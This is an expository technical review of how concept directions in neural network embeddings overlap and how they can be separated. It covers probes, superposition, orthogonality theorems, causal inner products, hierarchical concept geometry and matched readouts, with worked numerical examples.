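# Separating concept directions in neural embeddings when the directions are not orthogonal

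## Concept directions and how they come to overlap

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is often in the hundreds or thousands. For example, SigLIP 2 Giant, which matches images with captions, produces 1,536 numbers for each image. Networks compute embeddings at their inner layers as well as at their output. A single number in the list seldom means anything to a person, but directions in the space often do. For example, shifting a language model's embedding of "Long live the" in one direction makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" as the next word, and shifting it in another makes the capitalised "King" more likely relative to "king".

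In this literature, a concept is a property that someone can label, such as red, round, French or female. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept more strictly as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Male/female can vary independently of English/French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English/French cannot vary independently of English/Russian.

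How well a linear readout works can depend on how the property is labeled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear readouts of black versus white pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while readouts of "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. So a failure to find a direction for a property may only mean that the network represents a slightly different property.

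### The linear model

Suppose that d is 2 and that, in the embedding of a photograph of a red, round apple, redness adds the vector (1, 0) and roundness adds (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, here 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is also 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. The overlap between two concepts is the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

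The linear model generalises this picture to m concepts. In the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the embedding x of an input is

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $a_i$ is the representation vector of concept i and $z_i$ is the degree to which concept i is present. For any one input most of the $z_i$ are zero, and s counts those that are not. The apple has a 1 for red and a 1 for round, which puts it at (1.6, 0.8).

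Reading a concept back out is a separate operation. A linear probe takes the inner product of the embedding with a probe vector $b_i$, and under the linear model the result is

$$\langle b_i, x\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

The sum on the right is cross-talk, the response of one concept's probe vector to other concepts' representation vectors. Redness adds the vector (1, 0) to the apple's embedding. Using that same vector to measure redness gives 1.6 instead of 1, and the extra 0.6 comes from roundness. But the probe vector $b_i$ does not have to equal the representation vector $a_i$, and using (1, −0.75) as the probe gives exactly 1.

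Real embeddings only partly fit the model. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) approximates image embeddings as a sum of one part per concept. The sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the portion of the embedding that linear probes can read, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Lee and colleagues, who catalogue such exceptions, note that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

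### How researchers find and use directions

The idea became prominent with word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and got a vector very close to "queen". They then tested the same arithmetic on 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?". It got almost 40% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Later results depended heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

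Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the idea to concepts chosen by the user. To find a concept activation vector for "striped", for example, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of pictures of striped things from those of random pictures. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept, and is a probe vector in the terms used above. Kim and colleagues noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, give vectors that are far from orthogonal, which they considered natural and even useful for fine comparisons.

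The group-mean direction is simpler and needs no classifier. It is the mean embedding of the examples with a concept minus the mean embedding of the examples without it.

Researchers also use directions to change what a network does. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the embedding before the network continues its computation. Erasure removes a concept so that a linear probe can no longer detect it. The simplest form subtracts each embedding's component along one direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this kind of projection in 2016 to reduce gender bias in word vectors.

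Probe vectors and steering vectors are both arrays of d numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that they are different kinds of object. Their example is a well-known study of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a group-mean vector to embeddings, also projected the same vector out of them, and took both experiments as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length affects the result of adding it and not the result of projecting it out. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments as valid and dispute only the conclusion drawn from the two together.

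### Three causes of overlap

When the directions measured for two concepts have a cosine well above zero, the simplest explanation is that their labels co-occur. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. "Beard" and "necktie" both appear mostly in pictures of men, and their vectors point in similar directions, while "mustache" and "makeup" rarely appear together, and their vectors point apart. Co-occurrence can produce overlap even when the network keeps two concepts perfectly orthogonal. Suppose 80% of the red objects in a data set are round, but only 30% of the others are. The group-mean direction for red, which is the mean of the red objects minus the mean of the others, then contains the whole red vector plus half of the round one (0.8 − 0.3). If the two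 vectors have equal length, this direction leans about 27 degrees towards round. This overlap is in the estimate, so a better-balanced data set would remove it without any change to the network.

The network may also store the vectors close together. Zhou and Gerych (2026) tested for this in *ConceptBasis*, using 256 visual concepts in a 256-dimensional space. The root-mean-square overlap across all pairs of group-mean directions was .171. It fell to .111 when they estimated partial effects, meaning the change in the embedding that goes with one concept when the other labelled concepts stay fixed. Random directions in 256 dimensions would overlap by about .06, so chance does not explain the remaining overlap. Concepts missing from the list might explain some of it, since the method can control only for labelled concepts.

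One reason training can put two concepts near each other is that they often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks arranged words according to how often they are active together, so that overlap between words that tend to appear in the same passage helps to recover both instead of acting as noise. Co-occurrence in the training data can therefore shape the stored vectors, and co-occurrence in the labelled data can also distort the estimate of a concept's direction. Correcting for co-occurrence in the labels fixes the estimate but doesn't change the stored vectors.

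The remaining cause of overlap is having too few dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if the number of concepts m is larger than d, some concepts must overlap whatever the data look like. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane. If they are spread evenly, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is usually called superposition. It tends to do the least harm when concepts seldom appear in the same input, because their cross-talk then seldom matters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) lists this rare co-occurrence as one reason concepts share dimensions, alongside real structure in the data.

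Two concept directions can be orthogonal even when individual neurons respond to both concepts. For example, if each direction initially aligns with a different neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees in the plane they span makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions stay orthogonal and no information is lost.

### Angles depend on the inner product

The last layer of a language model computes the probability of each next word from the inner product of two vectors, one for the context and one for the word. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, leaves these probabilities the same, although the angles between word vectors can change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not single out one set of angles, and hence of cosines, as the true one.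 In the apple example, a suitable A leaves the red vector where it is and moves the round vector to (0, 1), which reduces their overlap from 0.6 to 0.

A change of coordinates leaves cross-talk unchanged. When $A$ acts on the representation vectors, its inverse transpose again acts on the probe vectors, so every $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ stays the same. A claim about overlap, however, holds only relative to an inner product. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about superposition, where the amount of overlap depends on the chosen metric as well as on the number of concepts.

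Park and colleagues responded by choosing an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. They estimated it from the covariance of the word vectors in the language model LLaMA-2, and most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal, an objection that Lee and colleagues credit to Golechha and co-workers. There is also some support for using ordinary Euclidean cosines. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, inherently tends to place independent concepts at nearly right angles in the Euclidean sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

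### What "separable" can mean

Calling two concepts "separable" can mean any of three things: a probe can read each concept correctly regardless of the other's value, one can change the first concept without changing the second, or the concepts' directions can be added without double counting. For example, if the directions for "red", "round" and "apple" each contain a piece of the other two, their sum counts the shared pieces several times.

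A method that does well at one of these tasks does not necessarily do well at the others. Zhou and Gerych scored reading by the chance that a random image with a concept gets a higher value than a random image without it. Group-mean directions scored .907, while the directions from their own method, with a third of the overlap, scored .868. Group means have an advantage here because they can use correlated concepts as clues, which helps prediction but makes it harder to isolate a single concept. For addition, Zhou and Gerych summed an image's scores on ten attributes and checked whether the image described ranked among the top five of 278. Their method scored .728 on this test, compared with .572 for group means. A network trained directly on the addition task scored .822, even though its overlap was almost twice that of their method (.104 against .057). Low overlap helped with addition,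 but it was not the only way to improve the score.

Those tests did not include edits, which can cause other problems. Erogullari and colleagues warn that steering an image towards "necktie" with an ordinary concept vector can also add a mustache. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing what a probe can detect from what the network uses, since a probe may detect a concept perfectly from numbers that don't affect the output.

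### Three views

One view is that separate concepts should have orthogonal directions. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under certain training conditions, a model needs orthogonal directions to handle unseen combinations of familiar concepts reliably. A second view is that representation vectors can overlap harmlessly as long as each probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the *other* concepts' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues find that this is the only requirement for accurate linear reading. A third view is that each concept corresponds to a subspace of r dimensions rather than a single direction. The circle of weekdays, which needs two dimensions, suggests this.

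Researchers disagree about how much of the reported overlap between concept directions would vanish if they corrected for co-occurring labels, and whether anyone can recover the directions without labels. They also disagree about how many concepts fit into d dimensions at a tolerable level of cross-talk, and how many dimensions a single concept takes up. The hardest question to settle from embeddings alone is whether one can change a concept inside a working network without damaging neighbouring concepts.

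## The view that separate concepts need orthogonal directions

A model is trained on only a small fraction of the possible combinations of concepts, but people expect it to handle the rest. An image model trained on many pictures of cats sitting on people should still recognise the person when a person is sitting on a cat. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under standard training, linear readouts always handle unseen combinations only if each concept adds its own fixed vector to the embedding and the vectors of different concepts are orthogonal. This is the strongest argument for orthogonality, because it starts from something people want a model to do.

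### Three requirements

Suppose there are m concepts with n values each, which makes n^m combinations. Training keeps the encoder, the part of the network that computes the embedding, fixed and fits one linear readout per concept on the embeddings of some of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues specify which sets of combinations count as valid training sets, and impose three requirements.

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some region of the embedding space where the readouts together report that combination.
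- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any valid set classify every combination correctly, including the ones they never saw.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on any two valid sets give the same probabilities. If one training set leads to 90% confidence that a picture shows a cat, every other valid set must lead to 90% as well.

Transferability implies divisibility, which Uselis and colleagues list separately because it concerns whether the space has enough room.

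The theorem covers two-valued concepts and readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual penalty for wrong yes-or-no probabilities. It holds for either of two families of valid sets. For m concepts, the first family contains all sets of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Each set in the second family contains one anchor combination and the m combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, so each set has 513 in the first family and 11 in the second.

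### From the maximum margin to right angles

The proof is easiest to follow with the small sets. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, called support vectors. The score for concept i is ⟨b_i, x⟩ + β_i, with probe vector b_i and constant β_i, and we scale it so that support vectors score exactly +1 or −1. Stability requires b_i and β_i to be the same for every valid training set, because two different linear readouts would give different probabilities for some x.

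Next, we show that every combination is a support vector. For the concept "red" and a red, round object, one valid training set has as its anchor the object's twin, which is identical except that it is not red. Every other member of the set differs from the anchor in some other concept, so our object is the only red example. A maximum-margin boundary has at least one support vector on each side, so our object must be one, and its score is +1. The same argument works for any combination, and the readout never changes. Every red combination therefore scores exactly +1 for red and every other combination exactly −1, whatever its other concepts.

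It follows that changing one concept always moves the embedding by the same vector. A maximum-margin probe vector is parallel to the shortest line segment between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its members. In the set just described, this segment runs from the red object x to some weighted average y of the non-red examples. In the set anchored at x, the non-red twin x′ is the only example of its class, and the segment runs from x′ to some weighted average y′ of red examples. The probe vector is the same in both cases, so the two segments match and

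$$y + y' = x + x'.$$

Both x and x′ are round, so both get the full score for "round". If y or y′ gave any weight to an example that is not round, the left side would score lower than the right. The same holds for every other concept, which leaves only one possibility: y is x′, and y′ is x. The difference between the object and its twin is then

$$a_i = x - x' = \frac{2\,b_i}{\lVert b_i\rVert^2},$$

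which does not depend on the other concepts. Each embedding is therefore a fixed starting point plus one representation vector for each concept that is present.

Orthogonality now follows in two steps. Making an object round does not change its score for red, so the probe vector for red has an inner product of zero with the representation vector for round, which means there is no cross-talk. The formula also makes each representation vector parallel to its own probe vector, so the two representation vectors must be orthogonal. The second step matters most, because overlapping representation vectors can have zero cross-talk if their probe vectors are not parallel to them. Maximum-margin training rules this out here by aligning each representation vector with its probe vector.

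In the example of the red, round apple, suppose the two vectors are not orthogonal. Redness adds (1, 0) and roundness adds (0.6, 0.8), so the four combinations are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8). Any three of these points make a valid training set. The table gives the maximum-margin probe for "red" for each set.

| Combination left out of training | Direction of the probe for "red" | Reading of the combination left out |
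|---|---|---|
| Red and round | (1, −0.75) | Correct |
| Neither | (1, −0.75) | Correct |
| Round only | (1, 0) | Wrong: read as red |
| Red only | (1, 0) | Wrong: read as not red |

A perfect probe exists, but gradient descent finds it from only two of the four training sets. If two vectors of equal length overlap less, with a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5, a probe trained on any of the four sets classifies all four combinations correctly, and only its probabilities vary. So in this two-concept case, accuracy only requires avoiding large overlaps, and exact right angles are required only if the probabilities must also be stable across training sets.

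The converse of the theorem is also true. If the representation vectors are orthogonal, Pythagoras's theorem implies that two examples with different values of concept i are at least the length of a_i apart, and exactly that far apart if they differ only in concept i. Any set with more than half of the combinations contains a pair that differs only in concept i, for every i, so gradient descent finds the same readouts from every such set. Uselis and colleagues add that when the vectors overlap, ordinary training may fail, but someone who can recover the vectors could still construct correct readouts from them. Their theorem therefore describes what gradient descent requires, and a different way of building readouts might require less.

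### Measurements in image encoders

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in three families of image encoders: SigLIP and CLIP, which are similar to each other, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They used datasets of images with known combinations of concepts, such as dSprites, which contains simple drawings that vary in shape, size, colour, orientation and position. They estimated the vector for a value such as "square" by averaging the embeddings of all the images with that value and subtracting the overall mean.

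They then measured how well sums of these vectors reproduced the embeddings, using R², the share of variance explained. They first rescaled the space so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. Every model beat the random baseline, but the sums left around half of the variance unexplained.

Vectors for changes in different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, while changes within a single concept had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.55. In an untrained encoder with random weights, the average across concepts was 0.32. Training therefore seems to make the directions for different concepts closer to orthogonal, though not fully orthogonal. When Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on synthetic data, both additivity and orthogonality emerged, especially as the number of concepts grew.

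To connect the geometry with performance, they trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate, and an untrained encoder scored lowest on both measures. The correlation held across training sets of very different sizes. However, R² measures additivity, not angles, so this result supports the first half of the theorem more than the second. The result also comes from comparing different models, and better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

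The theorem has other limits. The proof covers only concepts with two values, although the measurements include concepts with many. Stability is a worst-case requirement, since readouts trained on any two valid training sets must agree exactly. Uselis and colleagues leave a weaker, average-case version to future work. They also assume a fixed encoder whose readouts are retrained many times, whereas in practice developers train an encoder once, on one data set. Exact orthogonality also rules out superposition.

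### An inner product that makes concepts orthogonal

The theorem is about Euclidean angles because a margin is a Euclidean distance. For the last layer of a language model, Park and colleagues instead chose what they call a causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Verb tense and noun plurality are not causally separable, because they apply to different kinds of words.

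In this setting a concept W has two vectors. The probe vector $b_W$ is the direction that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" share, and its inner product with the context embedding predicts which word of the pair will come next. The representation vector $a_W$ is defined so that adding it to the context embedding makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting any concept causally separable from W, so $\langle b_Z, a_W\rangle = 0$ for every such concept Z.

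Now write the causal inner product of two vectors u and v as $u^\top M v$ for some matrix M. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, this matrix turns probe vectors into representation vectors: $a_W = M b_W$. Therefore

$$b_Z^\top M\, b_W = \langle b_Z, a_W\rangle = 0.$$

Orthogonality under the causal inner product is thus the same condition as zero cross-talk under the ordinary inner product. So Park and colleagues are closer than they may seem to the view that overlap between directions is harmless when the readouts are correct.

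To find M, they assume that a random word's value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable one. For example, learning that a word is French does not help to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The word must come from the vocabulary list and not from ordinary text, since French texts might happen to be more often about men. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary, the assumption implies that

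$$a_W^\top \Sigma\, a_Z = b_W^\top M \Sigma M\, b_Z = 0.$$

So both M and MΣM must make separable concepts orthogonal. The simplest choice that achieves this is M = Σ⁻¹, because MΣM is then equal to M. This gives the formula

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

Using it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors (rescaling them so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary inner products. Other choices of M also satisfy the conditions, because with d separable concepts, d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

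The near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 is informative because Σ comes from the whole vocabulary, without any list of concepts. Finding an inner product that works for 27 chosen concepts would otherwise mean little, since some inner product will make any set of linearly independent vectors orthogonal. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, still overlapped. The ordinary inner product gave a rougher version of the same pattern. It did worst on word frequency, where the direction from common words to rarer synonyms overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it. Whitening greatly reduced this overlap. It also increased the overlap between the English/French and French/German directions, which makes sense because both involve French.

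### Hierarchies and categories

The word-pair method needs contrasts such as "king" and "queen", but a concept such as "animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts with a stricter requirement. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal versus a bird, or of "dog" versus "cat". Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a higher inner product than "cat", adding the vector would favour "dog". Park and colleagues also use the shared value to give each vector a definite length, which lets them add and subtract vectors for different concepts.

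The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" then represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Since adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast, the animal vector is orthogonal to this difference. By similar reasoning, the animal vector and the difference between "animal" and "plant" are both orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". Each step down the hierarchy is also orthogonal to the step before it.

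This is a more flexible version of the orthogonality view. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement orthogonal to it, and the bird vector is the animal vector plus a different orthogonal refinement. Concepts that share a parent can therefore overlap a great deal. If the animal vector and the two refinements have equal length and are orthogonal to one another, "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5. Park and colleagues suggest that methods for extracting concepts from a network should look for "animal" and "mammal as opposed to other animals", because "animal" and "mammal" may be too closely aligned to disentangle.

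The vectors for the categories "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" are the corners of a solid shape. If the model can set the probabilities of the categories freely, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google with 2,048 dimensions. They estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words. As predicted, the cosine between a parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero. It was not close to zero without whitening, so the orthogonality depends on the inner product.

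They also added concept vectors to context embeddings. On average, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The reptile-mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, however, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three.

### Chance and the random-word objection

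*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these results are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. As evidence, it presents similar plots for concepts that should not fit the theory. Sadness and joy appeared orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words also produced right angles and simplices, as did untrained word vectors.

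The objection rests on how random vectors behave. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d terms, each with mean zero and variance 1/d², so it has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. The standard deviation is about 0.03 when d is 1,024 and 0.02 when d is 2,048, so unrelated directions will look orthogonal in any large model. The cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 in the image encoders are about three to four times the standard deviation for 1,024 dimensions. But the formula assumes that directions are spread evenly, and the cosine of 0.32 in an untrained encoder suggests that in real networks they are not.

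Whitening makes the problem worse, because it tends to make word vectors closer to orthogonal. If it made all word vectors exactly orthogonal and of length 1, the average of any N words would have an inner product of 1/N both with itself and with the average of any subset of those words. So the subset's average minus the whole group's average would be orthogonal to the whole group's average, which is the pattern predicted for "mammal" and "animal". The same would be true of a "child" group made of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a "parent" group that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

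Park, who led the work on hierarchies, replied that the plot of sadness and joy had not included an estimate of the joy vector. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, about ten times the chance level for Gemma-2B. The cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so these were not orthogonal. The hierarchical theory would predict a positive cosine between sadness and joy, even though they are opposites, because both are emotions and should share an emotion component.

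Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and pointed to a new version that had them. In one baseline, each concept got a randomly chosen parent, and the cosines moved far from zero. If a child and a parent are unrelated and have equal length, the child minus the parent has a cosine of about −0.7 with the parent, because the difference includes the negative of the parent. Chance alone therefore does not produce the parent–child result, which answers the simplest form of the objection. But chance alone would make the animal vector roughly orthogonal to "bird minus mammal", so that finding is much weaker evidence.

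In another baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, so that each concept kept its place in the hierarchy but got random words. Parents and children remained orthogonal, as the calculation with subsets predicts. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. This is the best evidence that the pattern reflects meaning. Animal words share a component that appears in any sample of them, and what distinguishes mammals is nearly orthogonal to it.

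Even so, this geometry may come from how often words appear together in text, rather than from any need the model has for it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers this simpler explanation. Nava and Wyart observe that words closer together in the WordNet hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text more often. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, bases its vectors on such co-occurrences. They prove that, in a regular hierarchy, the main axes of variation among the vectors separate broad groups first and finer groups later. For example, one axis separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Such axes are always orthogonal, so broad and fine distinctions end up at right angles.

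Nava and Wyart found this pattern in both word2vec and Gemma-2B's word vectors, well above a shuffled-label baseline. They then applied the parent–child test to vectors computed only from a formula for how co-occurrence declines with distance in the hierarchy. The cosines were close to zero, as in Gemma, but not exactly zero even without noise. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce approximate orthogonality between parents and refinements, whether or not it helps the model to control concepts separately. The theory applies directly only to models like word2vec and leaves out words with several meanings, which a language model has to interpret from context.

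## The view that overlap is harmless if the readouts are right

Orthogonal representation vectors prevent cross-talk, but well-chosen probe vectors can also prevent it when the representation vectors overlap. A probe reads concept i exactly if its inner product is 1 with that concept's representation vector and 0 with every other concept's. Neither condition involves the angle between two representation vectors. In the example of the red, round apple, the probe (1, −0.75) meets both conditions even though the vectors for "red" and "round" overlap.

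In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) base a method for image networks on the same idea. They give each concept, such as "sky" or "boat", one direction for writing it into the embedding of an image patch and another for reading it out.

### Matched readouts

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors, and B the matrix whose columns are the probe vectors. If z is the vector of concept values, the embedding is x = Az and the readings are BᵀAz. The readings equal z for every input exactly when BᵀA is the identity matrix.

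Such a B exists whenever the representation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To find it, try probe vectors that are themselves weighted sums of the representation vectors, B = AC. Then BᵀA = CᵀAᵀA, which is the identity if C is the inverse of AᵀA. This gives the matched readouts:

$$B = A(A^\top A)^{-1}.$$

The Gram matrix AᵀA contains the inner products of all pairs of representation vectors. If there are fewer concepts than dimensions, some directions are orthogonal to all the representation vectors, and adding a component in such a direction to any probe vector gives another exact readout. The extra component makes the probe longer without improving the reading.

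For example, take a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. Their Gram matrix and its inverse are

$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A^\top A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.333 & -0.667\\ -0.667 & 1.333\end{pmatrix}.$$

So b₁ = 1.333a₁ − 0.667a₂ = (1, −0.577), and b₂ = (0, 1.155). An input with two units of concept 1 and three of concept 2 has the embedding (3.5, 2.598). The probe b₁ gives 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 and b₂ gives 3, which are both correct. Using a₁ as the probe for concept 1 would give 3.5 instead of 2. Each probe vector is rotated 30 degrees from its own representation vector, away from the other concept's, so the two probe vectors are 120 degrees apart.

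### The cost in noise

Real embeddings also contain variation that the sum Az leaves out. Suppose this noise is independent of the concepts and has variance σ² in every direction. The readout from a probe vector b then has noise variance σ²‖b‖², so longer probe vectors give noisier readouts.

Overlap makes the matched probe vectors longer. If a₁ and a₂ have length 1 and are at an angle θ, a probe orthogonal to a₂ can respond only to the part of a₁ that is perpendicular to a₂, which has length sin θ. To give a reading of 1 for a₁, the probe needs length 1/sin θ, so the noise variance of its reading is σ²/sin²θ.

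| Angle between representation vectors | Overlap (cosine) | Noise variance, relative to orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 84° | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 4 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 33 |

For a single pair of concepts, moderate overlap adds little noise to the readouts. Uselis and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.1 between different concepts in image encoders, which would increase the noise variance by only about 1%. When two directions are only 10 degrees apart, the matched readouts are still exact on average, but any one reading may be too noisy to use.

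Exact readouts are therefore not always the best ones. Using a₁ itself as the probe keeps the noise variance at σ² but adds cross-talk of z₂ cos θ. The matched readout has a lower average squared error only if the average of z₂² is greater than σ²/sin²θ. At 10 degrees, the second concept's mean square must be more than 33 times the noise variance.

Noise is rarely equal in all directions. If its covariance matrix is Σ_ε, the exact readouts with the least noise are

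$$B = \Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}A\,(A^\top \Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}A)^{-1},$$

which is the earlier formula applied after rescaling the space to make the noise equal in all directions. The angle that determines the cost is the angle after this rescaling. Two vectors with a high ordinary cosine may be easy to tell apart if they differ along a quiet direction. The choice of inner product, which a language model's next-word probabilities leave open, therefore has an answer for anyone who wants to read concepts accurately and knows the noise.

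### Many concepts

When the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the matched readouts satisfy BᵀB = (AᵀA)⁻¹, so the noise variance of reading i is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse Gram matrix. For representation vectors of length 1, that entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from a_i to the nearest weighted sum of the other representation vectors.

Pairwise cosines can be a poor guide to the distance between a_i and the span of the other vectors. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.03, which would add almost no noise if there were only two of them. But 500 such directions roughly double the noise variance of each reading, 900 increase it about tenfold, and 990 about a hundredfold, because the other vectors together fill more of the space and leave less of a_i outside their span. By contrast, if every pair of concepts is at 60 degrees,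 the noise variance stays below twice the orthogonal value, however many concepts there are. These vectors overlap because they all share one component, and each probe only has to cancel that component.

Exact readouts for every concept are impossible once the number of concepts m exceeds the dimension d. They would require BᵀA to be the identity matrix, which has rank m, but BᵀA has rank at most d. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so any probe's inner products with them also add up to zero. A probe that gives 1 for its own concept therefore cannot give 0 for both of the others. If each reading may be wrong by up to ε, the three readings add up to at least 1 − 3ε. Since their sum is zero, ε must be at least one third.

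### Classifier weights and the patterns concepts leave

Computing matched readouts from the formula requires the representation vectors. Researchers usually train a classifier instead, which gives them a probe vector, but its weights can mislead when read as a map of where the concept is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second electrode records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, which means weights of (1, −1). The signal's own pattern is (1, 0) because it never reaches the second electrode, yet that electrode gets a weight of the same size as the first.

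Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the signal's trace in the data a pattern. These correspond to the probe vector and the representation vector. To convert filters into patterns, let ẑ = Bᵀx be the readings and write the data as x = Aẑ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the readings. (Here x and ẑ have mean zero.) The covariance between x and ẑ is Σ_xB, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the data. It is also AΣ_ẑ, where Σ_ẑ is the covariance matrix of the readings. Hence

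$$A = \Sigma_x B\,\Sigma_{\hat z}^{-1}.$$

For a single concept, this simplifies to a = Σ_x b/(bᵀΣ_x b). If there are as many independent readings as dimensions, A is the inverse transpose of B, which is the matched-readout relation in reverse.

In another of their examples, two classes have different averages in channel 1 but the same average in channel 2. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and channel 2 has almost none. Yet the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) and reaches 0.92, because it uses channel 2 to cancel noise that the channels share. With equally common classes, the formula gives

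$$\Sigma_x b = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the pattern is correctly confined to channel 1.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels containing a weak signal, a strong distractor and noise. Over 100 data sets, the weights of three kinds of logistic classifier had average correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

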